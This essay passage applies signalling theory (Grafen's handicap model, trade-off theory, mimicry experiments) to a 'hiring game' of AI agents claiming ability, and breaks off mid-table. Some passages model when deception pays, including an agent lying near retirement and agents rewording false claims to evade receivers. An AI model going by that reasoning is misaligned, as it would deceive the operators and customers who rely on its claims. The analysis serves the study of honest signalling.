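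Suppose a job is worth 1, as in the hiring game, and a degree costs capable applicants 0.5 and incapable ones 1.2. Only capable applicants will get degrees. If the degree cost everyone 0.5, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. Penn and Számadó quote Spence's condition that a signal cannot distinguish applicants "unless the costs of signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability". This condition concerns how costs differ between applicants and sets no minimum cost for capable ones.

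### Grafen's model

Most biologists accepted the handicap principle only after Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave it a mathematical form. In his example, the fitness of a male is

$$w = p^r q^a.$$

These letters have different meanings from those in the hiring game. A male's true quality, $q$, is measured as his chance of survival if he advertises at the minimum level, 1. If he advertises at level $a$, his chance of survival is $q^a$, which falls as $a$ rises because $q$ is less than 1. Females see $a$ but not $q$, and $p$ is the quality they infer. His mating success is $p^r$, where $r$ reflects how choosy females are, not relatedness (roughly, each female picks the best of $r+1$ males).

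Grafen found a stable pair of strategies in which better males advertise more and females infer every male's quality correctly. If the worst male has quality $q_0$ and advertises at the minimum level $a_0$, a male of quality $q$ advertises at the level

$$A(q) = a_0 - r \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln q}{\ln q_0}\right).$$

A worked example shows why these males advertise honestly. Let $r = 3$, $q_0 = 0.2$ and $a_0 = 1$, and compare a poor male of quality 0.4 with a good male of quality 0.7. The formula gives an advertising level of 2.69 for the poor male and 5.52 for the good one. If the poor male advertised at 5.52, females would take him for a good male and his mating success would rise 5.4-fold. But his chance of survival would fall 13.4-fold, so he would lose about 60% of his fitness. The good male gets the same 5.4-fold gain in mating success by advertising at 5.52 instead of 2.69, but his chance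 of survival falls only 2.7-fold.

Grafen concluded that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap", and that honesty requires waste. His argument begins with a male whose level of advertising is stable, meaning that he wouldn't benefit overall from changing it. Advertising slightly more would improve females' opinion of him, so it must also cost him at least as much as he would gain. This is correct, but it applies only to the cost of *exaggerating*. It doesn't establish the total cost of his honest signal, which biologists call the equilibrium cost.

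*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) attributes the positive equilibrium cost in Grafen's model to two further assumptions, that cost always rises with the intensity of the signal and that the worst senders do not signal and bear no cost. If cost starts at zero and can only rise, every better sender must bear some cost. Both assumptions may be realistic for many animals, but honesty does not depend on them.

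Grafen's own example shows that the equilibrium cost of a male's advertising is only loosely tied to his honesty. As the quality of the worst male approaches zero, the advertising of all better males grows without limit, because each has to outdo the males just below him. A good male's cost can therefore rise greatly because the worst males have changed.

### What full honesty requires in the hiring game

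Suppose that receivers hire everyone who claims to be capable. A capable sender earns $V - c_H$ by claiming and 0 by staying silent, so it claims if $c_H$ is at most $V$. An incapable sender earns $V - c_L$ by claiming, so it stays silent if $c_L$ is at least $V$. If both hold, only capable senders claim, and receivers do best to hire them all. Full honesty between strangers therefore requires

$$c_H \leq V \leq c_L,$$

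with strict inequalities if selection is to remove every alternative. The table applies this condition with $V = 1$.

| $c_H$ | $c_L$ | Capable sender's payoff if hired | Incapable sender's payoff if hired | Can full honesty be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | No, everyone gains by claiming |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | No, everyone gains by claiming |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | No, everyone does better to stay silent |
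| 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | Yes, at a high price |
| 0 | 1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | Yes, free of charge |
| −0.1 | 1.2 | +1.1 | −0.2 | Yes, and claiming is profitable in itself |

The last three populations are equally honest, although their capable senders bear very different signalling costs. Raising the cost equally for both types doesn't produce honesty. As it rises from 0 to 1.2, the population goes from one in which lying is advantageous to one in which no sender makes a claim, with no honest state in between. If $c_L$ is between 0 and $V$, full honesty is not stable, though partial honesty may be.

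Grafen's males meet the same condition. Taking logarithms turns his multiplied factors into sums. In these units, either male gains 1.7 from the higher level of advertising, but the good male loses 1.0 and the poor male loses 2.6, so only the good male benefits overall.

A high price can make honesty more fragile. At $c_H = 0.9$, a capable sender gains only 0.1 from a successful claim. If receivers refuse more than one claim in ten, perhaps by mistake, capable senders do better by staying silent. At $c_H = 0$, claiming is never worse for them than staying silent, however many claims receivers refuse.

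The price also affects how honesty begins. In a population where nobody claims and receivers refuse every claim, the first capable sender to claim loses $c_H$. If $c_H$ is positive, selection acts against capable senders that claim. If it is zero, their number can drift upwards, and if it is negative, they spread at once. As long as $c_L$ is positive, incapable senders have no reason to claim yet, and receivers that believe the claims begin to do well.

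The benefit of being hired may also differ between types, with $V_H$ for capable senders and $V_L$ for incapable ones. Honesty is then stable if $c_H$ is below $V_H$ and $c_L$ is above $V_L$, which is possible even if both types pay the same fee. For example, if a job is worth 1 to a capable sender but only 0.3 to an incapable one, then at any common fee between 0.3 and 1, only capable senders gain by signalling.

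### The general result

The hiring game has only two types of sender. Számadó and colleagues worked out which costs and benefits make honesty stable when quality varies continuously. In their model, a sender of quality $q$ signals for an amount $z$ of some resource, such as food from a parent, and gains a benefit $B(q, z)$ from receiving it. The receiver does best to give a sender of this quality the amount $\hat{z}$. The sender's fitness is $B + T$, where the trade-off function $T$ is whatever asking for $z$ adds to its fitness or (if negative) takes away. Honesty is stable if

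$$T(q,z) = D(q) - B'(\hat{z})\,(z-\hat{z}) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}B''(\hat{z}) + \varepsilon\right)(z-\hat{z})^2 + \dots, \qquad \varepsilon > 0,$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to $z$ and the dots stand for higher-order terms, which can take any form. The term $D(q)$ is what an honest sender pays or receives. The term with $B'$ cancels the benefit of asking for slightly more. The term with $\varepsilon$ ensures that small departures from $\hat{z}$, in either direction, reduce fitness.

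Only the last two of these terms affect whether honesty is stable. $D(q)$ can be positive, zero or negative, because it adds the same amount to all of a sender's options and so doesn't change which of them is best.

As an example, take a chick that always benefits from more food, so that $B = z$, and a parent that does best to give it exactly $q$, which here measures its hunger. With the higher-order terms set to zero, the chick's fitness is

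$$B + T = q + D(q) - \varepsilon(z-q)^2.$$

The chick's net payoff is highest when it asks for $z = q$, whatever $D(q)$ is. If $D(q) = 0$, honest begging carries no penalty. Asking for 0.1 too much would bring the chick 0.1 more food but add a penalty of slightly more than 0.1.

The chick still faces a cost for asking for more, even when its honest signal is free. This cost is unavoidable when quality varies continuously, because every sender could imitate a slightly better one. In the hiring game, the gap between the two types lets a capable sender make its claim at no extra cost.

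When fitness components multiply, as survival and mating success do in Grafen's model, the three terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or profitable. The formula describes only honest equilibria, and Számadó and colleagues stress that a population may never reach one, or may settle in a partly dishonest one instead.

### Why measuring honest animals is not enough

Many researchers have tested the handicap principle by measuring how much honest signals burden the animals that send them, and have often found less of a burden than they expected. Számadó and colleagues report that the peacock's train does not hinder walking or running, and that one study found males with longer trains take off faster. Begging calls also use less energy than many biologists had assumed.

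These findings count against the claim that honest signals must be costly, but they don't show that the animals face no trade-off. Money spent on a car can't be spent on a house, yet people with big houses often have big cars because rich people can afford more of both. Similarly, strong males may both grow longer trains and survive better. Grafen himself warned against looking for a negative correlation between handicap size and survival, since the males with the largest handicaps are also the best males.

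The cost of lying is harder to observe because it falls on animals that lie, and an honest population has hardly any of them. An experimenter has to set this cost directly.

### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, did so with 196 students in Budapest. In each of a game's 20 rounds, a computer made half of the students senders, of either high or low quality, and the other half receivers. The sender chose one of two neutral symbols, and the receiver, who saw only the symbol, decided whether to hand over a resource. A sender earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource. A receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

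The researchers varied how much more the "high-intensity" signal cost than the other signal. In one condition, both cost the same. In another, the high-intensity signal cost every sender 1,500 more. In the third, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. The third is a condition-dependent trade-off, in which the balance of extra cost and extra benefit differs between types of sender. In hiring-game units, where the resource is worth 1, the extra costs $c_H$ and $c_L$ were 0 and 0 in the first condition, 1.25 and 1.25 in the second, and 0.17 and 1.25 in the third.

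| Extra cost of the high-intensity signal | Honest signals | Receivers' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 for everyone | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| 200 for high quality, 1,500 for low quality | 71.0% | 58.1% |

Receivers did better than chance only in the third condition. Independently of these conditions, the researchers varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 for the high-intensity signal, used it for free or received 100 for it. Honesty was 60.3%, 57.0% and 59.4% respectively. These differences were not statistically significant, although the handicap principle predicts that honesty depends on the price of the signal.

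The 49.1% figure needs some care because, when both symbols cost the same, the researchers had to choose arbitrarily which one to label "high-intensity". Groups developed weak conventions of their own, half in each direction, and these cancelled out in the average. However, the receivers' decisions, which do not depend on the labels, were also no better than chance.

Even with the condition-dependent trade-off, honesty was far from complete. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the cheaper signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the other one. The students also showed some honesty where theory predicts none. When the high-intensity signal cost everyone 1,500, more than the resource was worth, high-quality senders still used it more often than low-quality ones, possibly because the students rotated between roles and each would benefit as a receiver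 if everyone were honest. Agents that only send signals would not have this incentive.

The researchers also did not test the hiring game's simplest honest case, in which a claim costs capable senders nothing compared with silence and costs incapable senders more than the job is worth. When the trade-off was condition-dependent and the high-intensity signal was "free" for high-quality senders, they received 200 for choosing the *other* signal, so they still gave up 200 by sending the honest one. The researchers varied $D(q)$ but kept the extra cost at 200.

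### An experiment with blue jays

*Why does costly signalling evolve?*, by Számadó and Penn, describes and criticises an experiment in which Polnaszek and Stephens (2014) trained pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages to play a signalling game. Red lights visible only to the sender showed which of two states was true. The sender signalled by hopping onto one of two perches, and the receiver responded by choosing a perch of its own. To make a signal costly, the experimenters made the sender fly back and forth before it could use the perch.

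When both birds earned food for the same response, senders were honest regardless of the cost of signalling. When their interests conflicted because senders benefited from one response regardless of the true state, senders were often dishonest if the cost was low and more honest if it was high. Receivers followed signals more often when the signals were more reliable.

Polnaszek and Stephens took this as support for the handicap principle. At first sight it also seems to contradict the hiring game, because the flights cost the sender the same amount $c$ in both states. But the benefit differed. The desired response was worth 1 to the sender in the true state and $a - b$ in the false state, where $a$ and $b$ were its payoffs with and without that response. Honesty then requires

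$$a - b < c < 1,$$

which is the condition for a common fee with unequal benefits. The cost of an honest signal was high only because the experimenters charged for true and false signals alike. Számadó and Penn argue that charging for false signals alone would have kept the birds just as honest.

They also doubt that the experiment reveals much about how signals evolve. The jays' quality was represented only by a pair of lights, which had nothing to do with a bird's ability to bear the cost, and the birds learned their behaviour through training. The second objection also applies to the students. Both experiments show that individuals respond to the payoffs in the predicted direction, but not that a population would evolve to do so.

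### Signalling trade-off theory

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. A trade-off exists when an organism cannot increase one thing without reducing another, and both may be benefits, such as present and future offspring. The theory predicts honest signals where senders of different quality face different trade-offs, and dishonest ones where they face the same trade-off. It also predicts that deceptive signals will cost about as much as honest ones. Some deceptive signals are clearly costly. A bird that fakes a broken wing attracts the predator to itself, but evidently gains more than it loses.

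A trade-off can also disappear during a sender's lifetime. An animal that will soon die has little to lose by risking its survival, so that risk no longer limits its display. Biologists call the increase in display "terminal investment". Weak animals may then signal as strongly as healthy ones. Many studies have found terminal investment, but others have not, and one model suggests that it benefits the animal only when death is imminent.

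An AI agent could be in a similar position shortly before its operator retires it. Suppose that lying costs an incapable agent 0.2 immediately and, if it is still running in the next round, another 1.0 in lost work. If the chance that it is still running is $s$, the expected cost is $0.2 + s$. Lying benefits the agent when $s$ is below 0.8, although the same lie would cost a permanent agent 1.2. Selection can favour a rule to lie near the end only if the agent's last earnings still increase how many times it is copied. If the operator decides which agents to copy before the final round, a lie in that round has no effect on the next generation.

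The theory's prediction about deception is incomplete because equal trade-offs prevent a signal from separating the types but don't ensure that deception lasts. Receivers must also keep responding to the signal. In the hiring game with free claims, liars spread until receivers stop hiring. With $c_H = c_L = 1.2$, nobody lies because nobody makes a claim.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

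Many defenders of costly signalling accept that honesty depends on the cost of lying. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014, quoted by Számadó and colleagues) wrote that "the potential cost of faking a dishonest signal" matters most in the theory. They apply the theory both to signals that are costly for honest senders and to signals that cost them very little. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) similarly explain the handicap principle by saying that extravagant signals can be honest because low-quality males would not ultimately benefit from faking them.

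In the hiring game, this means that $c_L$ must be at least $V$, and the critics agree, so the disagreement is partly about words. In 2015, Számadó and Penn wrote that critics of the handicap hypothesis classified their own models as "costly signalling". Ten years later, both were calling for biologists to give up the term. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, by Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), is hard to assign to either side. Számadó and colleagues count it as support for their theory because it, too, explains honesty through trade-offs.

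Számadó and colleagues deny that the dispute is merely semantic, and it does involve a factual question. Zahavi claimed that honest senders must bear a cost, and that the cost must be wasteful. If he were right, a population with $c_H = 0$ and $c_L = 1.2$ should not stay honest, but in the model it does. The vocabulary has also affected research. Many researchers who thought of honest signals as costly measured the costs to honest animals, which are weak evidence of what a liar would lose. An experimenter who tried to make AI agents honest by imposing a cost on every claim would be making the same mistake.

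### When the signal is text

A language model needs about as many tokens to claim falsely that it can do a job as to claim it truthfully. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents 1 unit per token, a 20-token claim would have cost any agent 20 units. So for plain text, $c_H$ and $c_L$ are nearly equal, and a longer claim raises both. A false work history might take somewhat longer to write than a true one, but full honesty requires the cost of lying to be at least the whole value of the job.

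If the job is worth the same to everyone, long applications or a fee per message therefore shouldn't make claims honest. Requiring agents to solve an arbitrary computational puzzle before they apply shouldn't either, unless computing power is the quality that receivers want to know about. Once the cost exceeded $V$, true claims would disappear along with the false ones.

Text can separate capable agents from incapable ones if producing it requires the ability it advertises. Suppose applicants must submit a correct solution to a sample problem, and each attempt costs 0.1. A capable agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts spends an average of 0.125 to get a correct solution. An incapable agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts would spend an average of 2.0, twice what the job is worth, so it does better not to try. This is Spence's model with a work sample in place of a degree. It works only if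 the receiver can tell a correct solution from a plausible one, because otherwise the incapable agent can submit its first attempt.

Receivers can also make the benefits unequal by paying partly by results. A flat fee charged to every agent then deters incapable agents but still leaves capable ones a profit. Finally, the cost of lying can come after the claim, through punishment or lost reputation. This is probably the main cost of lying in ordinary text, since writing the words takes so little effort.

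### The prediction

Between unrelated agents, the reliability of claims should depend on the cost of lying ($c_L$), not on the price that honest agents pay ($c_H$). If an experimenter raises $c_H$ and $c_L$ together, full honesty should not evolve at any level, and claims should disappear above $V$. If only $c_L$ rises above $V$, an honest population should be stable at any $c_H$ below $V$, including zero and negative values. With $c_L$ fixed at 1.2, lowering $c_H$ from 0.9 to 0 should make capable agents richer without making claims less reliable, whereas the handicap principle predicts that honesty will break down. Where the cost of lying is mainly lost future work, agents close to retirement should lie more than others, provided their last earnings still affect how many copies they leave.

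## Mimicry and the advantage of being a rare deceiver

In the hiring game, lies that take little effort succeed in an honest population but fail once liars are so common that receivers stop hiring. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. Biologists have studied it closely in Batesian mimicry, where a harmless species copies the warning signals of a harmful one.

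The naturalist Henry Bates proposed the idea in 1862. A standard example comes from the southeastern United States, where the highly venomous eastern coral snake has rings of red, yellow and black. The scarlet kingsnake has similar rings but no venom. In the hiring game's terms, coral snakes are the capable senders, kingsnakes are incapable senders that claim to be capable, and predators are the receivers. A predator counts as believing the warning if it leaves the snake alone. The kingsnake's rings are deceptive in the functional sense, because the snake survives and the predator misses a meal.

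Kingsnakes owe this protection to coral snakes. Without coral snakes, a predator that attacked every ringed snake would eat well and come to no harm. The larger the kingsnakes' share of ringed snakes, the better a predator does by attacking.

### How much deception receivers tolerate

Let $\varphi$ be the share of claims that are false. A receiver that believes a claim gains $G$ if it is true and loses $L$ if it is false, so believing is better than refusing when

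$$(1-\varphi)\,G - \varphi L > 0, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \varphi < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 2$, the receiver's tolerance is one false claim in three. If all capable senders claim, the population reaches this limit when a third of the incapable senders lie, because there are then 0.2 false claims for every 0.4 true ones. Below the limit, each liar earns the full $V - c_L$, however many others are lying. Above it, receivers that refuse claims do better than receivers that believe them, and as refusal spreads, lies stop working. Liars therefore harm each other only by making receivers less trusting.

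The limit depends on the stakes. If receivers gained 9 from a capable hire and lost only 1 from an incapable one, they would do best to keep believing claims until 90% were false. A predator's stakes are similarly unequal. Its $G$ is the injury or death it avoids by leaving a coral snake alone, and its $L$ is the meal it loses by leaving a kingsnake alone.

This helps settle whether signals must be honest on average. Számadó and colleagues deny that they must be. Searcy and Nowicki expect them to be, but only in the sense that receivers do better by responding to signals than by ignoring them. These positions are compatible because receivers can benefit from responding even when most signals are false. Suppose that only 5% of senders are capable, and that all of them claim to be, along with 40% of the incapable ones. Out of 1,000 senders, 50 make true claims and 380 make false ones, so 88%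 of claims are false. With $G = 9$ and $L = 1$, a receiver that believes every claim gains 450 and loses 380, for a net gain of 70. If it ignored claims and hired all 1,000 senders, it would gain 450 and lose 950, for a net loss of 500.

The claim is usually false, but it is useful because it raises the chance that a sender is capable from 5% to 12%. So signals can be false most of the time, but receivers must still benefit on average from responding to them. This requirement applies only where receivers can stop responding when they no longer benefit.

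### Clay snakes

In 2001, David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig published an experiment on whether a false warning works only where the true one exists. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes how the team placed about 1,200 snake replicas, made of modelling clay on wire, at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas. Coral snakes lived at 22 of these sites. Several weeks later, the team counted attacks by the tooth marks that bears, foxes, coyotes and other carnivores had left in the clay.

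Each group of replicas had one with a kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes and one in plain brown. The striped replica tested whether predators avoid bright colours in general. If predators ignored pattern, the ringed replicas would receive a third of all attacks. In Arizona, according to the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors, they received only about 13% of attacks within the coral snake's range but about 50% outside it. Their share was also well above a third outside the range in North Carolina, so ringed replicas fared worse than the others where there were no coral snakes.

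Attacks on ringed replicas rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rarer. On one Arizona mountain, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart. Receivers' trust can therefore vary over short distances, so a deceptive signal that works in one place can fail nearby.

### Butterflies and great tits

The snake experiment mainly compared places with and without the dangerous species. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, compared two sites where two nearly identical butterflies live in different proportions. *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably distasteful to birds, and *Adelpha serpa* is probably edible. They are about equally common at the site in Costa Rica, but the distasteful species is much more common at the site in Ecuador. At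 each site, the researchers put out 500 paper replicas of each species and 500 of an edible butterfly that mimics neither, then counted beak marks after four days.

| Replica | Attacks in Costa Rica | Attacks in Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| *A. iphiclus* (probably distasteful) | 30 | 10 |
| *A. serpa* (its probable mimic) | 56 | 9 |
| Edible butterfly | 52 | 17 |

In Costa Rica, the birds attacked the mimic about as often as the ordinary edible butterfly, so its resemblance gave it no protection. In Ecuador, they attacked the mimic about as rarely as the distasteful species. Frequency dependence predicts this difference, but the Ecuadorian numbers are small, and two sites about 1,500 kilometres apart can differ in many other ways.

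In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997) offered great tits one prey item at a time, in random order, and used a warning signal the birds had never seen. They varied how common the distasteful prey was and how bad it tasted. The mimics survived best when the distasteful prey outnumbered them. The distasteful prey survived better when there were fewer mimics, so the deceivers harmed the honest senders whose signal they copied. In the hiring game, capable senders suffer in the same way when liars cause receivers to refuse all claims.

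Honest senders cannot easily escape mimics by changing their signal. Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, points out that predators do not recognise a new pattern as a warning, so selection removes unusual individuals from the distasteful species. A capable agent that described its ability in a new way would have the same problem if receivers hired only agents that used the familiar words.

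Mimics, by contrast, can benefit from variety. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains that mimics and non-mimics can persist in one species if their fitness becomes equal before the mimics replace the non-mimics. Ground snakes have four colour patterns, one of which resembles a coral snake's. University of Michigan's *Mimicking venomous snakes* reports that selection favours each pattern only when it is rare. An observer who finds both honest and deceptive agents in a population should therefore not assume that one type is disappearing.

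### Why crude deception can work

The discussion so far has assumed that false claims look exactly like true ones. People can easily tell many mimics from the species they copy, yet predators often leave those mimics alone. Gilbert explains this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe decisions based on unclear evidence. A receiver that believes only the most convincing signals rejects many true ones, but if it lowers its threshold, it accepts more false ones. The best it can do is set the threshold according to how much each kind of error matters.

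Suppose that receivers in the hiring game can score how convincing a claim looks. Let $f_T(x)$ and $f_F(x)$ be the probability densities of the score $x$ for true and false claims. A receiver should believe a claim when

$$\frac{f_T(x)}{f_F(x)} > \frac{\varphi L}{(1-\varphi)\,G}.$$

If true and false claims look the same, the left side is always 1 and the rule reduces to the earlier limit, $\varphi < G/(G+L)$. If they look different, a receiver can keep believing the most convincing claims even when the overall share of false claims is above that limit.

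As an example, let true claims have an average score of 2 and false ones an average of 0, with both following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score that a receiver should believe is then

$$x^* = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\varphi L}{(1-\varphi)\,G}.$$

| $G$ | $L$ | Share of claims that are false | Lowest score believed | True claims believed | False claims believed |
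|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.65 | 91% | 26% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 1.55 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 1 | 60% | 0.10 | 97% | 46% |

As false claims rise from 20% to 60% of the total, receivers become stricter, and a lie's chance of success falls from 26% to 6%. This also hurts honest senders, because receivers now refuse a third of true claims. In the last row, missing a capable sender does so much harm that receivers believe almost half of all lies. A false claim with a score of 0.5 would fail in the first two rows but succeed in the last.

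Crude mimics should therefore do best where they are rare or where ignoring a true warning is dangerous. Selection on them to improve is also weaker under these conditions. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* calls this the relaxed selection hypothesis, but notes that predators in most studies still attacked inaccurate mimics more often than accurate ones.

The great tits provide some evidence about the stakes. According to Gilbert, when the distasteful prey was very unpleasant, the birds did not distinguish it from its mimics, whatever the proportions. When it was only slightly unpleasant, they distinguished the two if the distasteful prey was common. If it was rare, they did not, and the mimics had some protection but less than before. Mappes and colleagues reported only "indications" that the taste of the copied prey affected the mimics' survival, and the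 evidence for an effect of frequency is stronger.

Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, tested whether crude mimicry works better where the dangerous species is common. They compared Florida, where coral snakes are common, with North Carolina, where they are at the edge of their range and very rare. Kingsnakes resembled the local coral snakes more closely in North Carolina, and varied more in Florida. The researchers put out 300 clay snakes in each state. A third were accurate mimics, a third crude mimics with too much red and too little black, and a third brown.

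In North Carolina, carnivores attacked 21 replicas. Accurate mimics received an average of 12.5% of the attacks at each site, significantly less than the third expected by chance, while crude mimics received 40.6% and brown replicas 46.9%. As predicted, only accurate mimicry worked there. In Florida, carnivores attacked accurate and crude mimics equally often, but there were only nine attacks, and the averages imply that none were on brown replicas, so the result does not show that either kind of mimic was protected. The best evidence that crude mimicry is enough in Florida is the appearance of the kingsnakes there.

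The North Carolina data also suggest that a warning can be false most of the time and still work. Harper and Pfennig used museum specimens and published records to estimate how common each snake was. In the counties with kingsnakes, they found an average of 0.43 coral snakes per kingsnake, and none in the median county. At the average ratio, about 70% of ringed snakes would be harmless, yet predators avoided the accurate replicas. Such records are a rough guide, especially for a snake as secretive as the coral snake.

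### How drongos keep each lie rare

A deceiver can also stay below the receivers' limit by using several signals. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, makes false alarm calls that scare other animals away from their food, which it then steals. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by drongos in the Kalahari Desert and finds that the birds copy the alarm calls of the species they are trying to rob.

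The researchers also found that these species respond less to a false alarm when they hear it repeatedly, but keep responding if the call varies. Drongos exploit this by switching calls when they try to rob the same species again. Flower and colleagues write that drongos can thereby evade the frequency-dependent constraints that usually limit deception.

Suppose that listeners trust each type of alarm call until a third of the calls of that type are false. If they hear four true alarms of one type each day, a drongo can add two false ones. With three such types, it can make six false calls a day, three times as many, without exceeding the limit for any type.

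This advantage may not last. Vassar College's *The Need to Deceive* quotes the researchers' caution that varied calls "might not maintain deception indefinitely", because listeners may eventually get used to the whole repertoire. Listeners can also pay attention to who is calling. Siberian jays sometimes give their neighbours false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded calls to breeding jays, which fled sooner when they heard warnings from former group members than from neighbours or strangers.

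Language-model agents can reword a false claim with almost no effort, so they have a much larger repertoire than a drongo. Learning to distrust a particular phrase should therefore give receivers little protection. They should do better if they track the sender, or how often claims of ability in general turn out to be true.

### When receivers do not keep up

The limit $G/(G+L)$ shows when receivers would do better to stop believing, but they may take a long time to stop. The drongos' victims learn from experience, but a predator that attacks a coral snake may not survive to learn from it. Endeavors reports evidence that some predators avoid the coral snake's pattern from birth. Inherited avoidance can change only over generations.

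Deceivers may therefore continue to benefit after the reason for believing them has gone. Coral snakes disappeared from the Carolina Sandhills in the 1960s. The Scientist's *Snake imitators persist* describes a study by Christopher Akcali and David Pfennig, who expected the local kingsnakes to have become less like coral snakes over the 15 to 20 or so snake generations since. Instead, the resemblance had improved, probably because predators there still avoided accurate mimics.

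A delay also lets deceivers overshoot the limit. Suppose 1% of incapable senders in the hiring game lie, and the ratio of liars to honest senders among them doubles each generation. After six generations, 39% of incapable senders lie, just above the limit of one third. If receivers take four more generations to react, the figure reaches 91%, and a receiver that still believes every claim loses an average of 0.69 per sender.

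Receivers may be slow to react because rare deceivers do them little harm. When 1% of incapable senders lie, a receiver that believes all claims from 1,000 senders gains 400 from capable ones and loses only 12 to liars. Even if it could identify every liar without giving anything up, it would earn only about 3% more. Each liar, however, gets a job it would not otherwise have had. Selection therefore favours lying strongly from the start but favours better detection only weakly until liars become common. In a population of twenty agents, chance could easily hide a 3% advantage.

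Rare deceivers may also face less scrutiny. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, put out 4,800 mealworms in parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. They injected some worms with bitter quinine and others with water, marked both with squares of the same colour, and varied the share of harmless worms among them from 0 to 100%. Birds most often tasted a worm and left part of it when 40% or 60% were harmless, because colour was then the least reliable guide to taste. They did this much less when almost all worms were bitter, so a rare mimic was less likely to be found out.

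This evidence is only suggestive. Each park had a single proportion of harmless worms, so other differences between parks could have affected the results. Among worms that birds had attacked, partial eating peaked at intermediate proportions in Kyoto, but in Nanning it fell as harmless worms became more common.

In some markets, the receivers do not evolve. Suppose a firm copies its best-selling agents and sells to people who each deal with it only once. Lying may become so common that customers would do better to refuse to deal, but no customer sees enough lies to notice. Selection among the agents then favours lying however common it becomes, so deceivers no longer gain an advantage from being rare.

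### What else the receiver could do

A receiver's tolerance of deception also depends on its alternatives. Kokko, Mappes and Lindström (2003), in *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*, modelled a predator that can starve or be poisoned. It cannot tell dangerous prey from mimics, so it must either eat or avoid all prey with the warning signal. It can also catch other prey that is safe but hard to find. The predator does best to risk eating prey with the warning when food is scarce, and to avoid them when food is plentiful, even if the mimics are quite edible.

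An experiment with birds supports this. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Alternative Prey*, found that selection removed imperfect mimics when other prey was scarce, but that this selection was weaker when other prey was plentiful. A bird with plenty to eat loses little by believing a false warning, so in the terms of the hiring game, its $L$ is small and its tolerance is high.

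For an employer, good alternatives have the opposite effect. A predator that believes a warning passes up one prey item and can look for another, but an employer that believes a claim fills the job. If the employer could earn $k$ by filling it in some other way, it should believe claims only when

$$\varphi < \frac{G-k}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 2$ and $k = 0.4$, the share of deceivers that the receiver tolerates falls from one third to one fifth. Plentiful alternatives therefore protect deceivers whose signal means "leave me alone" but work against those whose signal means "choose me". Most false claims that AI agents would make to win work are "choose me" signals.

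### The prediction

A few liars should be able to invade an honest, trusting population of unrelated agents whenever a liar loses less by lying than it gains from the job. If receivers evolve too, the liars' earnings should begin to fall some time after the share of false claims passes $G/(G+L)$. The share should overshoot this limit by more when receivers change more slowly. If receivers cannot change, the liars' earnings should not fall as lying spreads.

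Raising $G$ relative to $L$ should raise the limit and let cruder lies succeed, while giving employers a better alternative should lower it. With $G = 1$ and $L = 2$, trust should start to decline once a third of claims are false. With $G = 9$ and $L = 1$, the limit is 90%, and trust should not decline at all in the standard hiring game. There, 40% of senders are capable, and if they all say so, at most 60% of claims can be false. To see receivers stop trusting claims at these stakes, an experimenter would have to reduce the share of capable senders to below 10%.

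## Why partial honesty is the likeliest outcome

When lying costs less than a job is worth, liars spread through a hiring market where receivers trust senders, and receivers then become less trusting. They don't have to stop hiring altogether, because accepting only some claims can make lying unprofitable while capable senders still find work, which leaves the population at a hybrid equilibrium.

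### Deriving the hybrid equilibrium

Suppose the cost of lying, $c_L$, is between 0 and $V$, that $c_H$ is lower than $c_L$, and that all capable senders claim. Two strategies can coexist at equilibrium only if they earn the same payoff, since otherwise the better one would spread.

Receivers that accept claims gain $pG$ per sender from capable senders and lose $(1-p)\alpha L$ to liars. Receivers that refuse claims earn 0. The two do equally well when

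$$\alpha = \frac{pG}{(1-p)L} = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.6 \times 2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

At this point one claim in three is false, which is the limit of receivers' tolerance. An incapable sender earns $\beta V - c_L$ by lying and 0 by staying silent, so these are equal when

$$\beta = \frac{c_L}{V}.$$

A capable sender then earns $\beta V - c_H = c_L - c_H$, which is positive, so claiming is its best option. The table sets $c_H = 0$ and includes a fully honest population for comparison.

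| $c_L$ | Incapable senders that lie | Claims accepted | Successful lies per 1,000 senders | Capable sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff per sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
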